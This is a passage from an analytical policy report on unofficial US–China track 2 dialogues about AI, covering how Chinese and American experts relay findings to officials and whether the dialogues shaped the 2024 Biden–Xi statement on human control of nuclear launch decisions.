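They did not count the participants, and many delegations are secret, so outsiders cannot fully check the claim. The lists from the digital economy dialogue partly support it. In October 2025 the eight Americans included an insurance executive, a consultant on Chinese technology and the head of Asia policy at an industry association, but nobody whose listed employer develops advanced AI models. The Chinese list has more technical people, though several of them specialise in chips. The delegates seem to have noticed the gap, as they proposed bringing AI companies into future dialogues, considering a separate dialogue on commercial uses of AI, and putting more technical experts on government delegations.

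Other dialogues have gone further in including people who work in AI. CPIFA's Chinese delegation in February 2025 included a senior vice president of the internet company Baidu, the founder of the start-up HiDream.ai and Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also included retired officials, who have a standing in Beijing that engineers usually lack. In 2026 CISS produced a podcast episode with "scholars and industry experts" who had long experience of track 2, which suggests that company researchers are no longer rare in these meetings. But a vice president may know the company's interests better than its models, and will probably defend those interests.

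By contrast, IDAIS started with scientists and then found that it needed policy experts. When the Venice meeting turned to enforcing the red lines, Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins joined the computer scientists, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Computer scientists can identify which model behaviours should worry governments, but they have no special knowledge of how states hold each other to agreements.

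The scientists have been at least as alarmist as the diplomats. A 2024 IDAIS statement quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) credits scientists with making safety discussions less political, and cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a strong example. That panel is a mixed precedent, because governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. American and Chinese scientists have agreed on alarming statements through IDAIS, but their governments have no part in approving them.

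The dialogues also share members. Xue Lan has taken part in both IDAIS and the CPIFA dialogue, and Xiao Qian of CISS attended the digital economy dialogue in 2025 as well as the meetings with Brookings. This overlap helps ideas spread between groups, but it also means that officials should not count the same recommendation from two dialogues as two independent opinions.

Engineers know details that governments and companies want to protect, so inviting more of them makes disclosure more likely. Guest and colleagues, who prefer a mainly technical group, advise organisers to forbid sharing technical specifics, choose participants who will obey that rule and keep the discussion conceptual. An engineer who follows the rule can still tell diplomats that a proposed test would not work, but may not be able to prove it by sharing results from an unreleased model.

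## How do findings reach officials in Washington?

American participants in a dialogue usually take its recommendations to officials in Washington themselves, though officials sometimes approach them first. Some of these routes leave much more evidence than others.

| Route | Who acts | What reaches officials | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing before and after a round | American participants | Plans for the round, then impressions of the Chinese side | Seldom anything public |
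| Memo | The institute | A summary of the discussion | A document in government files |
| Published paper | An expert or an institute | Recommendations | A dated public text |
| Congressional testimony | A committee and its witness | Analysis and recommendations | A written statement and a transcript |
| Floating an idea | Officials, through participants | The other side's reaction | Usually only people's memories |
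| Change of job | The expert and the new employer | Knowledge and contacts | A public career, but not what the person made of the dialogue |

### Briefings and memos

Before the May 2024 meeting in Thailand, the American team discussed its plans with officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices, according to DefenseScoop, and was due to see them again to discuss the results. The earlier meeting can matter as much as the debriefing, because officials who know the agenda can ask the team to find something out or warn it against a proposal that would interfere with their own negotiations. However, Chinese participants may then wonder whether the Americans are asking questions on the government's behalf.

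Other briefings are informal. The former senior official in that dialogue said that people with a government background could "go talk to our old colleagues and basically debrief over a beer". Shanahan, for instance, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and joined the dialogue right after he retired. These conversations can be franker than office meetings, but they leave no record, and the official may later forget where an idea came from.

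One participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without track 2, AI would probably not have been among the seven deliverables of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023. The participant argued that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before they would recommend it to their leaders. This is plausible, and it resembles what Carol Weiss called enlightenment. But the participant was anonymous, had a stake in the dialogues and named no official whose mind had changed. Jake Sullivan, by contrast, remembered preparing the proposal with his Chinese counterpart. Both accounts could be true if experts had already familiarised Sullivan's staff with the subject, but confirming this would require evidence from the staff.

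Memos leave a better record, but the Brookings and Tsinghua teams' reports to government departments are private. In principle, a researcher could request one from the Pentagon or the State Department under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law does not cover the National Security Council, which coordinates much of American policy on China.

### Papers and testimony

Experts often publish just before an official meeting, when officials and journalists are looking for ideas. Singer timed his Carnegie Endowment commentary to the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. Before the same summit, McGuire agreed in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the two presidents should discuss AI. He had led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, so he knew from experience what officials need before such a meeting.

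A paper's date can show what its writer proposed before the talks, but not whether any official read it. Sarah Beran, who advised Biden on China, told the news magazine The Wire China in March 2026 that a meeting with Xi requires a channel, designated negotiators and several negotiating sessions beforehand. A paper published the week of a summit is therefore probably too late to change what the leaders agree to, though it may still help with the talks that follow.

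Some of the better evidence that officials use outside work comes from *Reflections on a Rocky Decade*, a speech Beran (2026) gave at a forum on American–Chinese relations. She thanked six scholars, including Bonnie Glaser and Liz Economy, for "explaining and providing historical context that helped us craft policy". She did not say which policy, and people tend to be generous in speeches of thanks. Still, she was describing help she had received, whereas most claims about influence come from the people who gave the help. The kind of context she valued seldom leaves a trace in official texts.

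Congressional testimony leaves the fullest record. A committee invites an expert, who submits a written statement and answers questions, normally in public. The lawmakers who hear the testimony do not conduct the negotiations, but they can influence them through laws, budgets and their questioning of officials. A witness who has attended a confidential dialogue can present its general conclusions but cannot say which Chinese participant made a revealing remark. In a private briefing, the expert can at least describe what kind of person made it.

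Officials also use politicians to carry messages abroad. Before the 2023 summit, the White House wanted China to stop exporting the chemicals that Mexican producers turned into fentanyl. Beran told The Wire China that officials wanted everyone who went to China to raise the subject, and that Senator Chuck Schumer and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, both did. These visitors repeated a demand Washington had already made. Track 2 is more useful when officials do not yet want to make a proposal themselves, as happened with military contacts in the same period.

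### How the two militaries came to talk again

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. In response, China cancelled communications between theater (regional) commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and meetings under an agreement on safety at sea, according to China-US Focus. For the next 16 months the two militaries had little direct contact beyond routine channels such as defense attachés. By the summer of 2023, encounters with the Chinese navy and air force had become so dangerous that the Biden administration made resuming the talks a top priority.

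In July 2023, the Quincy Institute's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication* described years of detailed track 1.5 and track 2 discussions and crisis simulations, in which soldiers and civilians from both countries had looked for ways to stop a crisis from escalating. Official arrangements consisted mainly of communication links and non-binding guidelines. The experts' work had produced knowledge that officials could draw on, but it had not brought the governments back to talks.

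Beran became the National Security Council's senior director for China and Taiwan in 2023. She told NPR that officials raised ideas for resuming talks in track 2 dialogues, then negotiated through formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to resume military contact, and officials from the two militaries met at the Pentagon on 8–9 January 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

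Beran told The Wire China that the main preparatory channel for the summit ran between Sullivan and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. Ideas from Track 2 had to return to an official channel like this one because no retired general or professor could accept an offer for either government. In her speech, Beran said that dealing with Beijing had taught her to insist on, among other things, a written text and an "empowered negotiator", neither of which Track 2 has.

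Beran has not said publicly which dialogues carried the ideas. The Wire China (2024) reported one possible example. In early November 2023, half a dozen retired American officers quietly met retired Chinese officers in Beijing. The Americans included former NATO supreme commander Curtis Scaparrotti and former National Security Agency director Michael Rogers, and Pentagon and White House officials had asked the group to probe China's readiness. This supports the most important part of Beran's account, that officials deliberately used unofficial meetings to test Chinese reactions. But the summit was only a week away, which left little time to negotiate over ideas through formal channels, so the trip may have been a last check on a deal that was already taking shape.

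Other meetings took place around the same time. The Stimson Center's *The US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2024) records that four recently retired American generals and admirals met five Chinese counterparts in Beijing that November. This could be the same trip, though the number of Americans differs. The Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2023* (2023) reports that former officials from both countries also discussed security disputes in San Francisco on 7–9 November, at a meeting the Aspen Strategy Group held with the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School. Officials could have raised the same idea at several of these meetings, so it is hard to credit any particular one.

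Other explanations for the return of military contacts give track 2 a small role. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits the White House's sustained diplomacy. Beran herself described the return to The Wire China as a result of the official channel and did not mention track 2. In her speech she said that Pelosi's visit and the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 had frightened both governments into diplomacy. According to Fortune (2023), Beijing blamed its refusal to hold talks on American sanctions, including those that kept its defence minister, Li Shangfu, from visiting the United States. Beijing removed Li from office on 24 October 2023, about three weeks before the summit, which ended that obstacle as well.

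Track 2 therefore let officials test a format for talks before they formally proposed it, but it probably did not make the agreement possible. Beran's account is stronger evidence than most claims about track 2 because she speaks as an official who used the dialogues, not as someone who ran them. But because the ideas came from the government, we can learn little from the case about whether Washington would adopt experts' own proposals.

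### People who change jobs

After 23 years in the Foreign Service, Beran was due to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November 2026, according to the committee's *Sarah Beran Named as Next President of the National Committee* (2026). Having used track 2 while working in the White House, she would now oversee the committee's digital economy dialogue, whose recommendations are meant to reach officials.

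Leading Americans in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also came to it from government. Colin Kahl went from the Pentagon to leading the American delegation. Ryan Hass worked on China at the White House, and R. David Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that Hass effectively ran Xi's 2015 state visit. Edelman worked on technology in government and was involved for years in a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity. Hass and Edelman had both left government before the dialogue began in 2019.

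These careers show that the American team knows how officials work and whom to call. They do not show that the dialogue has influenced policy, because all three men moved from government to the dialogue. Kahl, for example, has proposed that the two countries notify each other of military exercises involving AI, but he may have been bringing the Pentagon's thinking to the Chinese experts rather than the reverse. A move from a dialogue into government would be stronger evidence. I.K. Gujral made such a move when he became India's foreign minister after taking part in unofficial talks with Bangladesh. Even then, a researcher would have to compare what the person wrote before joining the dialogue with what they did in office, since people also take long-held opinions into government.

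Some people take what they learned in the dialogue to other jobs. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, became executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Brookings webinar. The forum is an industry body that includes leading AI developers. He can tell companies how Chinese experts think about the failures of AI systems, and those companies may then advise officials. By that stage, an outsider could hardly trace an idea back to a meeting with Tsinghua.

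Former officials may be particularly useful to Washington because they remember earlier talks. Beran told The Wire China that Chinese negotiators arrived with notes from every past meeting, while American diplomats changed so often that they lacked this background. People like Hass and Kahl can supply some of it if their successors ask.

### What sceptical officials doubt

Hass said on the Brookings podcast that he had heard scepticism about track 2 both while he was in government and since he left, from people who ask how anyone outside government could advance discussions between governments. Shanahan, a participant, told DefenseScoop that he "understands completely" why many people are more pessimistic about these meetings, and that he could be cynical himself. He still thought the attempt worthwhile, given what was at stake.

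Edelman accepted much of Hass's criticism. He said that Track 2 participants are not the government and can never claim more access than official negotiators have, but that they can offer ideas. He compared their role to that of the UN group on cybersecurity, whose experts tried to anticipate where policy was heading and to reach common understandings.

The comparison is too favourable to track 2. Governments choose the experts in such a UN group, so its conclusions have readers in foreign ministries from the start, whereas participants in a private dialogue have to find readers. Edelman is right that nobody needs special access to have a good idea, and any official can find one in a published paper. But the confidential part of a dialogue, such as how Chinese experts reacted to a proposal, reaches officials only if somebody in government agrees to listen. The reply answers the criticism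 that track 2 pretends to be diplomacy, but it doesn't explain why an official should make time for track 2.

Others in Washington are suspicious of the Chinese hosts. *Pentagon should investigate Adm. Bill Owens's China collusion*, an undated opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, attacked retired American officers for their contacts with the China Association for International Friendly Contact. It cited a finding by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the association collected intelligence and conducted propaganda. The same association co-hosted the Stimson Center's meeting of retired generals in November 2023. An opinion piece is not government policy, but it may deter retired officers from attending such meetings and make serving officials reluctant to be briefed by those who do.

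### Less preparation under Trump

There is little public evidence of how the Trump administration has treated track 2 participants in 2025 and 2026. For instance, it is not publicly known whether the Pentagon still meets them before and after a round, as it did in 2024. Beran's comments on the administration's diplomacy suggest neglect more than hostility. In March 2026 she told The Wire China that the president himself seemed to drive preparations for his meetings with Xi, with "minimal preparatory work by U.S. agencies", and that the two countries were having almost no high-level conversations about AI safety.

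If agencies do little to prepare for talks, the experts who brief them have little to contribute to. Beran said in her speech that unpredictable meetings between leaders had reduced the value of preparatory channels, and that the administration had no central mechanism for coordinating policy. She said Beijing had once tried to shape American policy from the bottom up, using dialogues to build support, but had since learned to take every issue to Trump, who was more likely to give it a favourable hearing. Beran served under Biden and is not a neutral observer of his successor, but her account fits Asia Society's finding that the AI talks were thinly staffed.

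She made an exception for the economic channel between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, which she thought was working. That channel added AI to its subjects in September 2026, which creates a practical problem for the dialogues. Kahl and Shanahan know people at the Pentagon, and Hass and Beran know people at the State Department and the National Security Council, but informally briefing old colleagues will not help much if the official who needs the findings works at the Treasury.

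## How do findings reach officials in Beijing?

After a dialogue, American experts mostly report their findings by talking to people they know in government. Chinese experts do this too, but many can also send written advice through a confidential system that the Communist Party runs for its leaders. Its records could show whether an idea from a dialogue reached an official and what the official did with it. But the records are secret, so outsiders depend on interviews with the people who write and handle the reports.

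### Internal reports and leaders' comments

The basic document is the internal reference report (*neican*, 内参). Zhao (2022) interviewed six officials, nine scholars and three university administrators about how the system works for *Dig Deep and Reach Wide*. A report is normally about 6,000 words long. It describes a problem, proposes solutions and names the bodies that should act. The party's Central General Office, which manages the leaders' paperwork, receives reports every day from provincial party offices, the news agency Xinhua and other approved senders. Its staff select some of them and edit them into internal journals for the leaders.

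A leader who wants something done may write a comment, called a *pishi* (批示), on the report. The comment may say only "good", or it may order a ministry to carry out a recommendation. The custom goes back to emperors who wrote in the margins of reports, according to Bonnie Glaser's 2012 chapter *Chinese Foreign Policy Research Institutes and the Practice of Influence*, which is based on 25 years of conversations with Chinese researchers and officials.

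How ministries respond to a report depends heavily on the wording of a leader's comment on it. One scholar told Zhao about two such comments on reports he or she had written. In the first, a leader told a particular department to deal with the problem, and ministries soon investigated. In the second, a leader asked the relevant departments to study the report, and little happened. A leader's comment is therefore not proof that policy changed.

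Comments are also scarce. An official told Zhao that the Central General Office receives tens of thousands of reports a year and that the top leader comments on a few hundred. Xufeng Zhu, a specialist in Chinese think tanks, found in a 2009 survey cited by Glaser that nearly all the think tanks received fewer than five comments a year.

One famous success began on 3 March 1986, when four scientists wrote to the party leadership to propose that China invest in advanced technology. Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, wrote on the letter that the matter needed a quick decision. Over the next six months, more than 200 experts drew up what became the 863 Program, a national research programme that lasted for decades. Wang presents this in *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* as one of six occasions on which internal advice shaped policy. Another is a report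 that Wang himself wrote with the economist Hu Angang, so the caution about participants' claims applies in Beijing too.

### How one paper reached a minister

Glaser describes a case in which a scholar learned what happened to a paper. In 2005 Robert Zoellick, the US Deputy Secretary of State, called on China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system. Chinese officials were unsure what he meant and asked several institutes to assess his intentions. A well-known Chinese expert on the United States wrote a paper recommending a favourable response.

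University scholars generally have no authorised channel of their own for sending papers to officials, so they usually phone a department first and ask whether they may submit something. One scholar sent a paper to the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which led China's delegation to the Geneva AI talks in 2024. The department passed the paper up to Yang Jiechi, who wrote in the margin that his staff should implement the recommendation. A ministry official then told the scholar about the note.

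Glaser also mentions a senior expert who discussed the concept with Zoellick in 2005 and sent the same department a report on the trip. If this was the same person, a conversation with an American official led in a few steps to an instruction from the top of the foreign ministry, which is close to what organisers of track 2 dialogues hope for.

The case is better evidence than most because it includes a document, a reader and an order, but it still has gaps. Glaser heard about it from the scholar in a 2008 interview. She calls Yang the foreign minister, a post he took up only in 2007, so he either wrote the comment long after Zoellick's speech or was still a deputy minister when he wrote it. The other institutes' assessments may have recommended the same thing. The scholar considered the case unusual and told her that "it is rare to get any feedback".

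### Commissions, meetings and retired officials

Glaser's interviewees estimated that officials requested about a third of the reports from government institutes, and that researchers wrote the rest on their own initiative. Deadlines for requested reports can be short. Around 2005, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) had 48 hours to compare American policy towards China under two Chinese leaders. Officials often give several institutes the same question without letting them see each other's answers, because they want competing analyses.

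Ministries also hold consultations, typically with 10 to 15 scholars. A senior official opens the meeting, each scholar speaks for about five minutes, and a discussion follows. Afterwards the hosts write a report that records the range of opinion but subtly favours one policy. The scholars don't see the report, so a participant who presents a finding from a dialogue with Americans may never learn whether the hosts passed it on.

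Personal contacts can speed up the process. One expert told Glaser that he would phone a leader's secretary and ask him to "put our report on the top of the pile". Retired senior officials have more of these contacts than most scholars, which helps explain why they lead Chinese delegations. They also know what officials want from experts. For example, Cui Tiankai, who takes part in the AI dialogue of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, convened consultations with scholars in 2006 and 2007, when he was assistant foreign minister.

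Fu Ying, who started the Brookings–Tsinghua project, had a similar role in the 1990s, when she was an official in the foreign ministry's Asia department. She worked with Yan Xuetong of CICIR on a "new security concept", which held that countries should seek mutual security instead of treating one side's gain as the other's loss. A Chinese ambassador introduced the concept in December 1997 at an unofficial meeting of CSCAP, the network of Asia-Pacific institutes.

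A retired official's backing can also get an idea adopted by China's top leaders, though they may soon drop it. Zheng Bijian had run the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, under Hu Jintao. After a trip to the United States in late 2002, Zheng became concerned that Americans expected China either to threaten them or to collapse. In November 2003 he proposed the phrase "peaceful rise" in response, and within two months both Hu, by then the party's leader, and Premier Wen Jiabao had used it in speeches. By April 2004 the leaders had stopped saying it in public. *The Rise and Descent of "Peaceful Rise"* (Suettinger, 2004) suggests three explanations: tension over Taiwan, weaknesses in the theory and rivalry among the leaders. A well-connected person's ideas may spread quickly or fail for reasons unrelated to their quality.

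Joint texts can reach Beijing too. *Navigating Sino-U.S. relations beyond diplomacy*, a December 2023 article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, says that the digital economy dialogue's consensus agreements go to relevant agencies in both countries. It does not name the agencies or mention any response from them.

### More reports and tighter control

In January 2015 the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy on building "new-type" think tanks "with Chinese characteristics". It asked them to advise the party and government, explain official policy to the public and make China's voice heard abroad. The plan was to select 50 to 100 "national high-end think tanks" as special advisers. By 2024 only 29 had received the title, according to *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study by MERICS, a German institute that specialises in China. All 29 were official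 institutes, public universities or university institutes, and their work can go to the top leaders.

Scholars outside this group also gained access. Most of the scholars Zhao interviewed first encountered the system in the early 2010s. One, whose reports have since received comments from members of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, did not know what a *neican* was before 2013. Local party offices now seek out academics because the Central General Office ranks the offices by the reports they supply. Chinese universities submitted 8,166 advisory reports in 2011 and 25,805 in 2019. Government agencies accepted 56% of the 2011 reports and 45% of the 2019 reports. These figures cover every subject in the humanities and social sciences and include reports to city governments, so they are weak evidence about foreign policy in particular.

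Some institutions pay up to 100,000 yuan, about what the average academic earned in 2018, for a report that draws a comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Universities may also count such a comment as equal to an article in a leading international journal. Scholars who meet Americans to discuss AI therefore have a strong incentive to write up what the Americans say, but also to choose the parts that leaders are likely to find useful.

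Over the same period the party tightened its control. Since 2017 think tanks outside the state have needed an official sponsor to supervise their research, events and foreign exchanges. The Unirule Institute of Economics, a well-regarded private think tank that favoured market reforms, had to close in 2019. A Hoover Institution report found that Chinese hosts needed central government approval for the topics and foreign participants of a dialogue held in China, and that several long-standing track 2 dialogues had shrunk or stopped.

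Chinese scholars have objected to some of these rules. Jia Qingguo of Peking University said some scholars had missed conferences because permission did not come in time, and he proposed letting institutes approve most international conferences themselves, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'*. Prior (2026) reports in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that new rules in 2026 let the authorities stop technology specialists from leaving China. This may make it harder to bring Chinese engineers to meetings in third countries.

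### How close the AI institutes are to the state

Glaser describes Chinese foreign policy institutes as three rings around the leadership. Institutes in the inner ring see classified documents, regularly attend policy meetings and have authorised channels to the leaders. Those in the middle ring have less of this access. University institutes form the outer ring, although individual professors can be influential. Her chapter predates most work on AI policy, but the rings still help to distinguish the institutes doing that work.

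CICIR belongs to the inner ring and is part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In their 2002 article *Chinese Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, Glaser and Saunders compared its role to that of the CIA's analytical branch. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, in the middle ring, is directly under the State Council and has authorised channels, but its researchers see fewer secret documents.

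CISS is formally in the outer ring because it belongs to Tsinghua University, but its ministry projects and its people bring it closer. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and the centre's fellows include Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel. Shanghai's university experts have their own routes. Fudan's Center for American Studies had an approved channel to the foreign ministry by 2012, and Shanghai's party office takes reports directly from think tanks that the city helped universities set up. It is not clear whether Fudan's newer AI specialists use either route. One of them, Yao Xu, is secretary-general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. He appeared with Lu Chuanying of Tongji University on CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast episode that included the question of whether track 2 is "merely talking".

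The China AI Safety and Development Association is hard to place in the rings because it is a network with no secretariat, as Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* points out. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* calls it official, whereas Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, credit leading experts with creating it. Both descriptions can be true if the experts built the network and the government then let it represent China abroad. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggested that China was positioning it for that role. Its members are prominent scientists and professors, so an American who persuades one of them still depends on that person to find a way to reach officials.

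Concordia AI, a private AI safety organisation in Beijing, is the furthest from the state. Even so, it worked with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory on the laboratory's 2025 risk framework, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

| Institute | Link to the state | Likely route to officials |
|---|---|---|
| CICIR | Part of the Ministry of State Security | Its own channels to the top leaders |
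| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | State academy under the State Council | Authorised channels, mostly to ministries |
| CISS | Centre at a public university | Ministry projects and former officials |
| Fudan and Tongji experts | Staff of public universities in Shanghai | Ministry contacts, perhaps the city's party office |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of leading institutes | Its members' own connections |
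| Concordia AI | Private organisation | Joint work with state-backed bodies |

### Does closeness to the state help or hurt?

Critics say exchanges with such institutes are not really unofficial. *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (2025), from the East Asian Institute in Singapore, argues that many foreign policy institutes that look academic or non-governmental are "white glove" organisations, a Chinese term for fronts. It says they work under the supervision of the party's central foreign affairs office and must accept that the party commands diplomacy. MERICS also warns that Chinese think tanks often bring Beijing's messages to track 1.5 and track 2 meetings.

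In February 2000 a Chinese government paper threatened force if Taiwan put off reunification indefinitely. Beijing worried that Washington would overreact, and institute researchers told foreign contacts that the threat merely repeated existing policy, according to Glaser and Saunders. MERICS thinks the Center for China and Globalization, a private think tank, tests foreign reactions to ideas without committing Beijing. In reply to the study, the centre stressed that it is independent of the government and the party. If MERICS is right, Beijing uses unofficial contacts much as Beran says the White House did before the military talks resumed.

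Others think independence is the wrong standard. Hayward (2018) argues that foreigners should take Chinese think tanks seriously on their own terms, and not assume that private funding makes an institute better at representing society. Glaser found that the institutes with the most influence on foreign policy were those with close ties to the government, party or army, partly because they had reliable ways to send advice upwards. A fully independent Chinese institute might speak more freely with Americans, but what it learned would be less likely to reach officials. The foreign ministry also has reason to listen to think tanks because it is short of technical specialists.

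An institute's access to officials doesn't ensure that its reports will tell them things they don't want to hear. After American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the first report to the leaders apparently came from the army's Academy of Military Sciences, which had excellent access. The report concluded, probably wrongly, that the attack was deliberate. The academy's analysts believed it had shaped the leaders' response because it arrived first. Experts at other institutes privately thought a deliberate attack made no sense, but they were unwilling to challenge the official conclusion.

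Secrecy can make internal advice franker than public statements. Zhao found that officials tolerate more criticism in classified reports, though local officials may object when a report exposes their failings. A scholar who repeats the official position at a conference could therefore be more critical in a classified report afterwards. But the scholar's bonus and promotion may depend on pleasing the officials who read it. Closeness to the state probably makes it easier for findings to reach officials, especially facts about American thinking, which leaders want and scholars can report with little risk. It helps much less with advice that China should change its own policy.

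### What an American can infer

Glaser and Saunders advise foreigners to consider the setting of a discussion first. In a formal session, particularly with Chinese officials present, a participant is more likely to deliver a message, so the exact wording can reveal nuances of official policy. A private conversation is a better guide to what the speaker thinks and what Chinese experts are debating. Junior researchers often agree with their seniors in public, so foreigners can infer little about their opinions from their silence.

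Zhou Bo of CISS has written in the Financial Times that China restrains Russia from using nuclear weapons, which seems to differ from Beijing's political support for Moscow. MERICS suggests that a writer who says such things may be showing courage, that the authorities may tolerate the dissent because it is useful, or that they may have arranged it. MERICS considers the last explanation more likely when a text appears in a foreign language or outside China, but outsiders can rarely be certain.

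When several Chinese experts say the same thing, their statements may not be independent evidence. Party offices brief the heads of major institutes on leaders' decisions, sometimes in more detail than the press receives. After a conference of ambassadors in July 2009, institute directors learned of foreign policy guidance from Hu Jintao that the published account left out. If people from three institutes use the same new phrase within a month, they may all have heard it from the same source. The shared phrase is still useful to know about, because it suggests that official language has changed.

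Public writing by an institute close to the leadership shows at least that a subject is acceptable to discuss. In May 2026 CICIR published an essay on relations with Washington that warned about loss of control over AI, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. An American reader could reasonably conclude that Chinese experts were free to discuss the danger and that leaders had probably heard of it, though the essay did not commit Beijing to any agreement.

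The same caution applies to the new enthusiasm for dialogue that Jack Shanahan noticed among Chinese participants in September 2026. Xi had agreed to official talks in May, so enthusiasm had become safe to express. The participants may have felt it for years, or they may have been following their leader. Shanahan could learn more by asking them privately what they would want from an agreement and who in Beijing would object to it.

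Chinese researchers commonly report on meetings abroad, so Americans should also expect their own remarks to be passed on. Glaser and Saunders found that quoting a senior American policymaker or a prominent scholar makes such a report more credible, whether or not the information is accurate. A former Pentagon official who speculates over dinner about what Washington might accept could appear in a report to the foreign ministry as a source on American policy. It therefore helps to say clearly which remarks are personal guesses.

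## Did unofficial talks lead to the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Several participants in track 2 dialogues on AI believe that those dialogues helped bring about the agreement. Their claim is worth checking closely because the agreement is the most important official result credited to the dialogues, and because many of the relevant documents are dated, which makes it possible to check the order of events.

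### What the presidents agreed

The two governments published separate summaries rather than a joint text. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) both record a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence does not mention AI in either version, but it appears in a paragraph about AI.

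The summaries differ on the rest. In the American summary, the presidents also stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, and affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems. The Chinese summary omits both points and mentions only international cooperation and "AI for good for all".

Neither government defined "human control" or "the decision to use", or proposed a way to check the other's compliance. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the declaration was not a formal agreement. Its scope is also narrow. According to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing forces to carry them out. The Lima sentence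 clearly covers only decision-making.

A warning system that uses AI could wrongly report incoming missiles and leave a president only minutes to respond. If the president ordered a strike, a human would have made the decision, and the government could say it had kept its promise in Lima. Shanahan considers indirect effects like this less well understood than the danger of an automated launch. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on red lines instead.

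### The claim for track 2

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who wrote that article, told NPR in September 2026 that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in track 2 "on this very topic". NPR paraphrased him more mildly, saying that informal discussions "helped tee up" the agreement. Shanahan's own words imply that there would have been no agreement without the dialogues, which is much harder to show than NPR's version, that they made an agreement easier to reach.

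People at Brookings have made similar claims for their dialogue with Tsinghua. Colin Kahl, who leads its American team, said at the Brookings webinar in January 2025 that the teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of launch decisions, and that the presidents had "endorsed this principle". He did not say that the presidents had taken it from the dialogue. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of these discussions laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision, but gives no evidence. Xiao Qian of CISS, who also spoke at the webinar, described what the dialogue had achieved but did not claim that it had influenced the presidents.

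Shanahan is a good witness to what the experts discussed, but he had left government before the Lima meeting, so he has no inside knowledge of why Xi agreed. In his 2025 article he called the agreement an important beginning and traced earlier versions of the principle through official documents, but did not credit track 2 talks. The article was mainly about future risks, so the omission doesn't contradict what he told NPR.

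### When experts took up the subject

Chinese scholars were writing about AI and nuclear risk for foreign institutes by October 2019, the month of the first Brookings–Tsinghua round. Shanahan's notes list a chapter by Li Xiang on AI and arms control, published that month in a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute volume on strategic stability. The chapter shows that the subject could be discussed, but it doesn't show that anyone had proposed a rule about launch decisions.

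Fu and Allen (2020) gave the first public account of the dialogue in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, after three confidential rounds. The teams had discussed off-limits targets, human oversight, training data and international norms, and agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. But Fu and Allen mention nuclear weapons only in a comparison with the Cold War, so the teams either had not yet agreed on nuclear launches or did not want to publicise an agreement.

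Jacquelyn Schneider's first war-game scenarios included nuclear weapons, so the teams did discuss them at some point in the early years. She told the webinar that the participants turned out to be ready to talk about the subject, but gave no date. In April 2022 an article from CNAS (2022) described several conversations over the previous six months with retired Chinese military leaders about the risks of military AI. According to the article, nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision. If so, a promise of human control would have described what both militaries were already doing.

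The earliest published record of an agreement between American and Chinese experts on this principle seems to be the summary that Ryan Hass and Kahl wrote for Brookings in April 2024. Three months earlier, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* had recommended that the two governments seek agreement on it as an early success in their official talks.

### What the governments were doing

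American officials had taken up the principle well before that.

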